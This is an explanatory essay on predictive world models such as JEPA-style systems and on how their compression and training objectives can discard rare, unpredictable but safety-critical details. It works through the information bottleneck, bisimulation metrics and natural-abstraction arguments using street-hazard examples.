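# What predictive world models learn to ignore and why it matters for safety

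## How predictive world models choose what to represent

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action an agent might take. Quanta Magazine has compared it to a computational snow globe, a miniature of reality in which an AI system can test a decision before acting on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, lists three main uses. A robot or vehicle can plan with the model while operating, a developer can train another system on futures the model simulates, and an evaluator can use the model to rank possible behaviours.

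World models compress heavily. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, contains about 150,000 numbers. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small research system that reduces each frame to 192 numbers. A model that compresses this much must discard most of what the camera recorded, and training, rather than a person, determines what it keeps. This matters for safety because the model might discard rare hazards, signs of what people are about to do, or small causes that grow into large effects.

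### From camera frame to action

LeWorldModel, like most predictive world models, has two neural networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns the observation $o_t$, the camera frame at time $t$, into a list of numbers called a latent representation, $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$. The predictor takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent representation, $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$.

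The planner then uses the predictor to choose actions. A user supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into $z_g$. The planner draws many random action sequences, runs the predictor forward $H$ steps for each, and scores each by the squared distance $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$ between the predicted end state and the goal. It draws new sequences close to the best ones and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new frame and plans again.

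The planner works only on the latent representation, never on the frame itself. If two situations have the same representation, they get the same plan, however different their frames look. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger Meta model trained on over a million hours of internet video, and acknowledges that what its robot planner can do depends on what the representation captured.

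### One street, two kinds of prediction

Suppose a car's camera shows a residential street. Leaves flutter, clouds drift, a traffic light is green, and a child stands at the kerb.

A pixel-prediction model outputs the next frame itself, and its training score adds up the errors over all the pixels. The foliage may fill a third of the picture and the light a few dozen pixels, so most of the avoidable error is in the leaves. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* describes a similar street, where a pixel model may focus on the leaves and miss the colour of the light. But the light and the child are also part of the picture, so leaving them out makes the model's total error slightly higher.

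A latent-prediction model predicts its encoder's representation of the next frame, not the frame itself. The main family of these models is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 while chief AI scientist at Meta. If the encoder discards the leaves, their motion can't cause prediction errors. It can keep the clouds with almost no added error because they change slowly and smoothly. The traffic light's colour is easy to predict from one frame to the next because it seldom changes, but the timer that controls it is hidden from the camera. The moment of change is therefore hard to predict, like the flutter of a leaf. The child's next step is also hard to predict unless the child's posture indicates it.

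### The loss, and why it needs two terms

Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For LeWorldModel that number is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\, R(Z).$$

The left-hand term is the prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted representation and the one the encoder computes from the next frame. The term $R(Z)$ is a regulariser, a penalty on the representations $Z$ of a whole batch of frames, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.1 by default).

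Prediction error alone is not enough to train the encoder, because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. Training can lower the error by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict, and the easiest target is a constant. If the encoder maps every frame to the same 192 numbers, the predictor can reach zero error, but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly identical representations, from dimensional collapse, where the representations vary along only a few of the available directions. Training by reconstruction is much less prone to collapse, because a constant has no information about which frame to reconstruct.

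LeWorldModel takes its regulariser, SIGReg, from *LeJEPA*. SIGReg projects the batch of representations onto many random directions (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and penalises departures from a standard bell curve along each one. A collapsed batch produces a spike instead of a bell curve, which raises the penalty. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes another way to prevent collapse, which keeps the variance of every component above a threshold and pushes the correlations between components towards zero. V-JEPA 2 computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocks the training signal from passing through that copy.

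These safeguards can fail. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of 256 64-dimensional representations that varied in only 32 dimensions, and tuned them to score well on SIGReg. The test accepted 90% of these batches as properly spread out. Using more random directions did not help the test detect the problem, but using larger batches did.

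Even a perfect regulariser would control only how widely the representations spread, not what they describe. An encoder could satisfy it with many well-spread numbers about clouds and house fronts. Something similar happens in practice. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that when little of the frame responds to a robot's actions, an encoder can discard both the pusher and the objects it pushes and still meet the prediction objective.

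### The argument for discarding detail

The people who build these models discard information deliberately and for good reasons. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. LeCun's design therefore lets the encoder drop information that is hard to predict. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) contrasted JEPAs, which can ignore such detail, with generative models, which must predict all of it. Assran and colleagues use blades of grass as their example of such detail. Quentin Garrido, a Meta researcher who works on V-JEPA, told Quanta Magazine that "discarding unnecessary information is very important" and that the model aims to do it efficiently.

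*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks of the same size trained on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations. The network that predicted representations was better at recognising actions in the Kinetics-400 video set (73.7% against 68.6%), but the two nearly tied on a test that depends more on motion (66.2% against 66.0%). *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) describes a planning task in which the observations contain random noise. The advantage of predicting representations over predicting the raw input grew as the noise increased and the plans got longer, and it was largest at 25 planning steps.

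But the experimenters designed the noise in that task to have no bearing on the goal. The result therefore supports discarding details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant, but doesn't show what happens to details that are unpredictable and important. Advocates' wording tends to blur the two properties. LeCun's slides refer to details that are "irrelevant and unpredictable", while Bardes and colleagues write "irrelevant or unpredictable". The "or" also covers details that are unpredictable but important, and whether models discard those is most of the safety question. The loss above measures predictability and has no term for relevance.

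Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, identifies the main unresolved technical question about JEPAs as whether the predictable features are also the useful ones. Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton, would still bet on JEPAs as a critical component of robotics within about five years. The reason for optimism is that DINO, an image model trained in a similar style, learned features that work well for a wide range of vision tasks. DINO's success is evidence that such features are useful for ordinary vision tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they would capture a safety-critical detail such as a child at a kerb.

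### Testing whether a fact survived

Researchers need a measure of information to find out whether a representation still contains some fact. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable, such as the colour $C$ of a traffic light, before observing it. It is defined as $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. If the light is red half the time and green the other half, its entropy is 1 bit, or about 0.693 nats with the natural logarithm.

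Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is $I(Z;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z)$, where $Z$ is the latent representation and $C$ is the light's colour. The mutual information is the full 1 bit if the representation determines the colour, and 0 if it doesn't help predict the colour at all. If the representation indicates the right colour 90% of the time, whichever colour that is, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53 bits about the light.

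Mutual information is hard to compute for long lists of numbers, so researchers usually use a probe. They freeze the encoder, collect its representations of frames with known colours, and train a small classifier to predict the colour from them. For the fifty-fifty light, accuracy near 0.50 is chance, and accuracy near 1.00 means that the representation encodes the colour. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports both measures for a one-bit feature, along with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the representation uses. If the probe fails and the effective rank is high, the encoder has dropped this one fact, whereas a low rank may mean that the representation has collapsed.

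A model can encode information in a form that a simple probe recovers poorly. In LeWorldModel, a linear probe for a block's angle had nine times the squared error of a more flexible probe (0.187 against 0.021). Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is available, not that the predictor or planner uses it.

### Control and relevance

Some facts are at more risk than others. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sorted information by whether the agent's actions can change it and whether it affects the reward, the score that the agent tries to maximise. Their example is a person opening a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant, and the bird that it scares away is controllable and irrelevant. The weather is relevant but uncontrollable (the usual word is exogenous), and a plane in the distance is neither controllable nor relevant.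 On the street, the same grid looks like this:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the car's own speed, its distance from the crossing | the car's reflection in a shop window |
| Exogenous | the traffic light, the child at the kerb | the leaves, the clouds |

(The child is only roughly exogenous, since a child may react to an approaching car.)

*Denoised MDPs* defines useful information as only what the agent can control and what is relevant to the reward. For example, an agent whose task is to let light into a room can ignore the weather. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather. More generally, a model can leave out a factor the agent doesn't control if that factor adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does. A traffic light fails this condition because its colour changes the reward for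 driving on, and *Denoised MDPs* itself cites traffic lights as information that may not be safe to ignore. For safety, a feature should therefore count as relevant if its value changes which action avoids harm, not merely if it affects the reward.

Current methods treat exogenous features very differently. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the latent representation into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable part for control, on the assumption that visual distractions fall into the other. In the street example, a perfect split would exclude the traffic light as well as the leaves from the part used for control. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four groups separate and trains the two relevant ones to predict the reward, so it can retain an exogenous feature that is relevant to the reward.

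That approach depends on a reward signal. Pendharkar argues that control-based training provides no signal for learning a feature the agent cannot affect, and prediction-based training provides none for a feature the model cannot forecast. In a small synthetic experiment, JEPA-style models trained without reward labels did lose a relevant feature of this kind. Rewards also capture safety only partly. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for punctuality does not need to distinguish an empty pavement from one where it will narrowly miss somebody to earn its reward.

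### Four faults and three suspects

Suppose now that the child steps out and the car does not slow down. An observer on the pavement sees one failure, but it could have come from any of four faults:

- The training data contained no child stepping off a kerb, or nothing like it. A search of the data would show this.
- The data contained such cases, but the encoder did not represent what distinguished them. A probe can test for this.
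- The encoder represented the child and the telltale posture, but the predictor averaged the possible futures into one. Checking whether the forecast includes the dangerous branch would reveal it.
- The forecast included the step into the road, and the planner gave it no weight or the brakes came on too late. Finding this takes a closed-loop test, one in which the system's own actions shape what it sees next.

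Averaging is the least obvious of these. Say that nine children in ten with this posture stay put and one walks two metres into the road. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 0.2 metres, where no child ever ends up. Under absolute error it is the median, which is zero: the child stays on the kerb. Bardes and colleagues derive the median result for V-JEPA's own loss. (V-JEPA predicts representations and not positions, but the arithmetic carries over.)

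LeCun's 2022 proposal addressed this with an extra variable that the system could vary to produce a range of plausible futures. But according to *VJEPA* (2026), the original V-JEPA kept a deterministic regression objective, which yields one prediction per input. In the same Quanta article, the neuroscientist Karl Friston said the approach still lacks a proper way to encode uncertainty.

The faults can also occur in sequence. In a hypothetical case from *Towards Safe World Models*, a robot's internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

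The faults at the start of the chain are likely to occur with rare hazards. A mattress on a motorway may never appear in the training data, and if it appears in one frame in a million, it barely changes the average prediction error. Driving has so many kinds of rare hazard that encountering one of them is not unusual.

Human intention is hard to predict for a different reason. The evidence is often tiny, such as a glance or a shift of weight, and even a perfect reading of the frame may leave the outcome uncertain. Uncertainty that remains when the whole present observation is known is called aleatoric uncertainty. When it is present, a single forecast averages the possible outcomes together and loses the dangerous one.

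In chaotic systems such as the weather, the future may follow from the present by fixed laws, but differences too small to notice grow until they determine the outcome. A ball glancing off a kerb is somewhat similar. A centimetre's difference in where it hits the edge can determine whether it drops back onto the pavement or rolls into traffic, and a representation that records positions more coarsely than that loses the cause of the outcome.

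## Information theory: why rare hazards carry little weight

A model that has to discard most of its input needs a criterion for what to keep. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the best-known mathematical criterion. They started from a gap in Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how many bits it takes to send a message but not how much the message matters to its recipient. Engineers who compress sound or pictures fill this gap with a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error. Tishby and colleagues objected that the right distortion function is seldom known, and that picking one arbitrarily amounts to choosing features arbitrarily.

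Their alternative is to name a second variable, $Y$, and to count as relevant whatever the signal $X$ reveals about it. If $X$ is a recording of speech, $Y$ could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice gives a different summary of the same recording. The best summary $Z$ is the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The objective penalizes $I(X;Z)$, the number of bits the summary retains from the signal, and rewards $I(Z;Y)$, the number of bits it provides about $Y$. Each bit about $Y$ offsets $\beta$ retained bits. At $\beta = 0$, information about $Y$ has no value, so the best summary maps every input to a single point, much like a collapsed encoder. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary keeps finer detail.

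In a world model, $X$ is what the camera has recorded so far and $Y$ is what it will record next. *VJEPA* calls this version the predictive information bottleneck. The case for compression is strong because most of a long recording has no bearing on the future. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020) explains that as a recording gets longer, its entropy grows much faster than the information it carries about the future. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) sets out two limits on what a representation can hold. It can't carry more information about the future than the past contained, or more than it retained from the past.

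The formula assigns the same value to every bit of information, regardless of whether it describes a cloud or a child.

### A rare hazard and a slow cloud

Suppose that a hazard, say a mattress on the road, appears in 1 frame in 100,000. Someone who knows only that frequency and then sees the hazard gains $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, which is a lot for one yes-or-no fact. But this happens so seldom that it adds only 0.000166 bits per frame on average. The frames without a hazard add another 0.000014 bits, because they only confirm what anyone would have guessed. The entropy is the sum of the two. With $p = 0.00001$,

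$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.00018 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the hazard can add at most 0.00018 bits per frame to $I(Z;Y)$, even if it is perfectly predictable from the present frame.

Suppose a cloud pattern has two equally common values and keeps its present value in the next frame with probability 0.99. The next value has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to about 0.08 bits once the present value is known. The present value therefore carries about 0.92 bits of information about the next one, some 5,000 times the hazard's maximum.

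The cloud scores well because it changes slowly within each recording but differs between recordings, which gives the model something to learn. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) show how strongly real training can favour such features. They trained encoders on simulated films of a moving dot and real films of a pendulum, with random visual noise added. When the noise changed in every frame, a probe could recover the dot's position and the pendulum's angle about as well as a supervised model. When each film had one fixed noise pattern, the encoders learned to recognise which film a frame came from, and the probe's error rose towards the level of random guessing as the noise got stronger.

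Both methods in that experiment were contrastive, meaning the encoder learns to pick the true next frame out of a set of wrong ones. Gulati and Nemenman solved the problem by drawing the wrong frames from the same film as the true one, so the fixed pattern no longer helped tell them apart. This result may not carry over to a model like LeWorldModel, which makes no such comparisons. The solution also has a drawback for safety, because it removes the reason to encode anything that stays constant through a film, which may include an icy road.

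### Bits and harm

An ideal bottleneck might still keep the hazard despite the 5,000-fold gap, because a flag that is almost always off takes very few bits to store. The bottleneck selects features by how much information about the future they provide per bit stored.

The table compares three features, assuming that the model either keeps a feature completely or drops it. The certain warning is a sign that appears in 1 frame in 100,000 and always precedes the hazard. The ambiguous posture is that of the child at the kerb in the earlier example. It appears in 1 frame in 10,000, and one child in ten then steps out. The harm column assumes that missing the hazard causes a million units of harm and that a wrong guess about the clouds causes one, perhaps by leaving the camera's exposure slightly off.

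| Feature | Storage cost (bits per frame) | Information about the future (bits per frame) | Worth storing when β exceeds | Harm avoided (units per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud pattern | 1 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Certain warning | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 1 | 10 |
| Ambiguous posture | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 11 | just under 10 |

The clouds carry thousands of times more information than either warning, but either warning prevents about 20 times more harm. The posture's value is slightly below 10 because the car also slows for the nine children who stay put. The harm values are invented, but the ranking by harm holds as long as missing the hazard does at least 49,000 times as much harm as a wrong guess about the clouds.

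The table also shows that rarity alone doesn't make an ideal bottleneck drop a feature. The certain warning is the first to become worth storing. The posture is more easily lost because nine times out of ten nothing follows from it, and at $\beta = 5$ the ideal summary drops it but keeps the clouds. This is a problem for hazards that depend on human intention, which hardly ever have a sure sign.

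A designer can change the ranking by choosing a different $Y$. If $Y$ is whether the car should brake, the clouds contribute no relevant information. But the hazard still contributes at most 0.00018 bits per frame, because changing $Y$ does not make it more common. To make the hazard count in proportion to its harm, the designer has to weight errors by how much harm they cause. That requires choosing a distortion function, which Tishby and colleagues wanted to avoid.

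### Ten thousand examples in a billion frames

A model may still learn a hazard that accounts for only a small number of bits. A hazard that appears in 1 frame in 100,000 appears 10,000 times in a billion frames, and image classifiers routinely learn a category from about a thousand pictures. If the model has spare capacity, encoding the hazard lowers its loss slightly, though this benefit has to be weighed against any penalty for using that capacity. Collecting enough driving data to include the very rarest events is a separate problem.

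A rare feature adds few bits to the bottleneck because the bits are averaged over frames. A neural network also has to store in its weights how to recognise the feature, and that takes the same room whether the feature appears once an hour or once a year. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies of fictional people, mixed them into ordinary web text, and tested how many of the facts each model could recall.

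A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies that made up 20% of its training text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, accuracy stayed near zero when they made up as much as 30% of the text but reached 80% when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where each fact takes up a fixed amount of the model's capacity and reduces the loss in proportion to how often it appears. Below some threshold frequency, a small model reduces its loss more by using that capacity for general patterns in web text, so it doesn't learn the fact.

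This weakens the reply, because whether a model learns from the 10,000 examples also depends on how frequent they are relative to the rest of the data and on the size of the model. Gu and colleagues even improved recall by removing some of the biographies. In one test with the larger model, keeping 56% of them raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often, while keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero.

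However, the threshold falls quickly as models grow. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Hazards should also be easier to learn than biographies. A model can't infer one fictional person's birthday from another's, so it has to store each fact separately. But a mattress, a ladder and a fallen branch are all solid objects on a road that should be clear, and a model that has learned this may not need to store each one separately. A large model could therefore cope with many rare obstacles. This argument is weakest for small models that run in vehicles and for hazards that resemble nothing else in the data.

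### What compressed networks forget

Older research took capacity away from image classifiers and checked what they lost. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) did this by pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

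| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a disproportionate change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear in the last column by chance, so the figure for 30% pruning is weak evidence of a real effect. The counts in the later rows are far higher than chance would produce. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it changed the accuracy of 170 classes relative to the rest. Some of these classes improved, though the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

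Hooker and colleagues also found that uncommon attributes were over-represented among the images whose most common label changed after pruning. They concluded that unpruned networks devote most of their capacity to such cases. But part of what the networks lost was noise, since human reviewers judged the official label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of these images, against 9% of the others. Many of them were also difficult for unpruned networks, which labelled only about 40% of them correctly.

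Later tests have had mixed results. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used four methods to prune classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. The classifiers generally lost accuracy earlier, and lost more of it, on rarer conditions. This happened to some degree with all four methods, including removing weights at random. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the rare-hazard case because its classes actually differ in frequency.

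In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) found that a similar pattern can result from pruning too much of a small first layer. In a small network that identifies attacks on internet-connected devices, removing 80% of the weights in every layer halved the average score across classes, from 0.542 to 0.271. The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38. When Biswas protected those 192 weights and pruned the other layers as before, the score dropped by only 0.013. About 95% of the original drop therefore came from how the network was pruned, not from a shortage of capacity. Biswas doesn't think this overturns the results of Hooker and colleagues, whose networks had far larger first layers that the standard pruning software leaves intact.

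*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. Wu, Semenova and colleagues compressed three language models with 11 methods and asked them questions about well-known and obscure subjects. On the PopQA question set, the compressed models still answered more of the well-known questions correctly, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second question set. The original models may have answered few of the obscure questions correctly, mainly those whose answers they had learned most firmly or could guess from a name, and compression would be less likely to affect those answers.

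All of these studies remove weights from a trained network or reduce their precision, while a world model's encoder compresses each frame. The studies are therefore evidence about capacity in general. They support the fairly modest claim that overall accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes, often but not always including rare ones.

### Enough to predict and enough to act

Even with unlimited capacity, a model keeps only what its training objective rewards. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) works out which objectives guarantee a representation that contains enough information to act well. The paper calls a representation sufficient if, whenever two situations share a representation, the same behaviour is optimal in both. A stricter version requires every action to have the same long-run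 value in both situations, which guarantees that a standard learning algorithm can find the best behaviour from the representation alone.

They compared three objectives, each of which maximises a different mutual information:

- The forward objective, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, asks how well the present representation and the agent's action predict the next representation.
- The state-only objective, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, leaves out the action.
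- The inverse objective, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, asks how well the representations before and after reveal which action the agent took.

Rakelly and colleagues proved that only the forward objective is sufficient for every possible reward. For each of the others, they built a tiny world in which a representation can maximize the objective while merging two situations that call for different actions. An agent using that representation earned half the best possible return. For the inverse objective, requiring the representation to also predict the immediate reward did not help, because the two merged situations had the same immediate reward and differed only in what came later.

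The same failures appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, because the player doesn't control the fruit. In a variant where the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, the state-only objective failed to capture whether the gripper was open. The training data came from random play, so the current frame gave no indication of whether the gripper would be open in the next. Adding random coloured circles to the background made these poor representations worse. Rakelly and colleagues compare the fruit to a traffic light and the gripper to a car's own headlights.

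The state-only result matters for models that learn from internet video, which has no record of anyone's actions. The danger is probably smaller with such video than in the game, because people don't act at random. A driver's behaviour usually follows from what is visible on the road. Rakelly and colleagues note that the state-only objective is sufficient when both the world and the agent's behaviour are deterministic.

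The guarantee for the forward objective assumes that the representation reaches the true maximum, the model fits every probability perfectly, the data include every situation, and the input contains the complete state of the world. Rakelly and colleagues point out that an objective that fails under these generous conditions will also fail under realistic ones. But an objective that succeeds under them can still fail in practice, because a representation that falls 0.00018 bits short of the maximum may have lost the hazard.

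### Why a perfect predictor would lose nothing important

Suppose a model exactly predicts the probabilities of all future observations and rewards for every sequence of actions. If two situations have the same representation, then every plan leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both. Each plan therefore has the same expected harm in both, so the information the model dropped can't change which plan is safest. The model would keep the child's posture, because posture affects the probability that driving on leads to a collision, and a collision is visible in later frames.

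*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) expresses the same ideal as the condition that, given the representation, the rest of the observation history adds no information about the future. In principle, this provides a test, because if older frames improve the forecast, the representation has dropped something useful. In practice, a missing hazard would hardly change the result of a test that averages over all frames, since the improvement could be at most 0.00018 bits per frame.

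The argument requires a model that predicts rewards as well as observations. In Pendharkar's experiment, a bit changed at random, and the agent earned a reward when its action matched the bit. The match affected only the reward, so keeping the bit didn't help a model that predicted only future images. This doesn't contradict the proof by Rakelly and colleagues, which assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, whether the action matched the bit would affect the next state, so the bit would help to predict that state.

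Pendharkar's result also shows that the problem is a poor target rather than a lack of capacity. Widening the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy on the missing bit only from 0.51 to 0.56, still close to chance. *VJEPA* builds in the preference for predictable features by defining a nuisance as anything independent of the future target. An unpredictable signal may still not count as a nuisance if it helps to predict something else.

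A model that predicts only a short time ahead can lose useful information even when its prediction target is otherwise right. For some systems, the horizon makes no difference. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) analyses a moving object whose present position and velocity contain all the information relevant to its future, so predicting one step ahead is equivalent to predicting the entire future. A camera frame seldom contains that much information. Suppose a car passes a sign that warns of ice in 400 metres. At 20 metres per second and ten frames per second, the ice is 200 frames away. The sign's wording is almost no help in predicting the next frame, so once the sign is out of view, a model trained only on next-frame prediction gains little by remembering it. A model trained to predict 20 seconds ahead would benefit from remembering the sign, but it would also face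 far more uncertainty about everything else.

### Bisimulation, a rival criterion

Bisimulation metrics replace predictability with consequences. Pendharkar credits Ferns and colleagues (2004) with the definition. Two situations are at distance zero if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, under the same actions, however different they look. In its usual form the distance between situations $s$ and $s'$ satisfies

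$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

The difference $|r(s,a) - r(s',a)|$ is the gap between the immediate rewards of taking action $a$ in $s$ and in $s'$. The term $W_d$ is the average distance between the possible next situations of $s$ and those of $s'$ when they are matched as closely as possible. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later differences less weight. The maximum selects the action for which the two situations differ most.

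With the costs from the earlier table, a frame with the certain warning is at least a million units from an otherwise identical frame without it, because driving on is disastrous in one and harmless in the other. A frame with the ambiguous posture is at least 100,000 units from one with a harmless posture, because one child in ten with the ambiguous posture steps out. Two frames that differ only in their cloud pattern are about 34 units apart if $\gamma$ is 0.99. How often each situation occurs doesn't affect these distances. A representation that preserves them would separate frames most by the certain warning, less by the posture and far less by the cloud pattern.

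Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained encoders to match such a metric, and Pendharkar reports that the resulting representations were much more robust to irrelevant distractions than those trained by reconstruction or contrastive learning. But the metric depends entirely on the reward, so it doesn't capture any harm that the reward leaves out.

Rarity also matters during training, even though the metric itself doesn't depend on frequency. An encoder learns the metric from samples of real data, and it can learn the distance to a hazard only from samples that contain one. With random batches of 256 frames, a hazard that appears in 1 of every 100,000 frames turns up about once every 390 batches.

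## Abstraction theory: what chaos erases and what still matters

The information bottleneck and bisimulation both require a person to first choose either a target to predict or a reward. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has looked for a criterion in the physical world instead. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth described the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same concepts, mostly the ones people already use, and that these concepts mostly consist of information that stays relevant far away in space or time.

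Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles. Someone across the room needs only about six numbers to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. The motion of a single molecule affects its neighbours but makes no noticeable difference across the room. If the hypothesis is right, a world model that compresses a street into a short list of numbers should tend to keep information about the cars and people, even if no one specifies that it should.

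### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main early result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$th player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so the mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ can't rise from one player to the next. It also can't drop below zero, so it has to level off. In the long run, the only information about the original message that survives is therefore information that each step transmits almost perfectly.

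*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact condition for variables with finitely many values. Two successive messages carry the same amount of information about the original if and only if, in every pair of messages that can occur together, both support the same beliefs about the original. In the physical version, the players are nested layers of the world around an object, like shells of air around the bottle, and any influence must cross each layer to reach the next.

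The theorem describes a limit, so it is easy to misapply. Suppose each player passes on a yes-or-no message correctly 99% of the time. The message is right 91% of the time after 10 passes and 57% after 100, and after 1,000 it is no better than a guess. The tenth player still has good information, even though none survives in the limit. Similarly, a detail whose influence eventually fades can still matter to a car that has two seconds to brake, so a model can't safely drop it just because it fades.

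### How chaos erases information

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* explains why so little information survives in many physical systems. Its example is a gas modeled as tiny billiard balls bouncing in a box. Wentworth told AXRP that each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's angle, so even an observer with very precise initial measurements soon has no idea where any ball is. But collisions conserve total energy, so an error in the estimate of it doesn't grow. The best long-range forecast keeps the energy and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. The essay argues that even a superintelligence would make this forecast, because its instruments would have limited precision too.

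The essay also shows that a few unknown inputs can make a function's output almost unpredictable. Suppose a function is chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs still faces $2^{50}$ input combinations, and almost exactly half of them give an output of 1. The 999,950 known bits therefore provide less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this. The exceptions are quantities like energy, which a few unknown bits barely affect, and the essay leaves open how to characterise them in general.

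### Twenty digits of the doubling map

The doubling map shows the same process with one number. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it and keep only the fractional part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

Doubling a number $x$ and keeping only the fractional part takes 0.3 to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the point. The 21st binary digit changes the starting value by only about half a millionth, but after 20 steps it is the first digit and determines whether $x$ is above or below one half.

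Suppose an instrument measures the starting value to 20 binary digits, and each later digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each step removes one known digit. After $t$ steps, the state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width $2^{t-20}$, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint of that interval. Suppose also that $x > 0.99$ is dangerous. The table shows the strongest warning each kind of forecast can give across all possible measurements.

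| Steps ahead | Known digits left | Highest possible midpoint forecast | Highest possible probability of x > 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9995 | 100% |
| 14 | 6 | 0.992 | 64% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.984 | 32% |
| 17 | 3 | 0.938 | 8% |
| 19 | 1 | 0.75 | 2% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

From step 15 onwards, the midpoint forecast can't exceed 0.99, so it can't flag the event. The starting interval is still informative at step 15, though, because a probabilistic forecast gives one interval in 32 a 32% chance of danger and rules out danger for the other 31.

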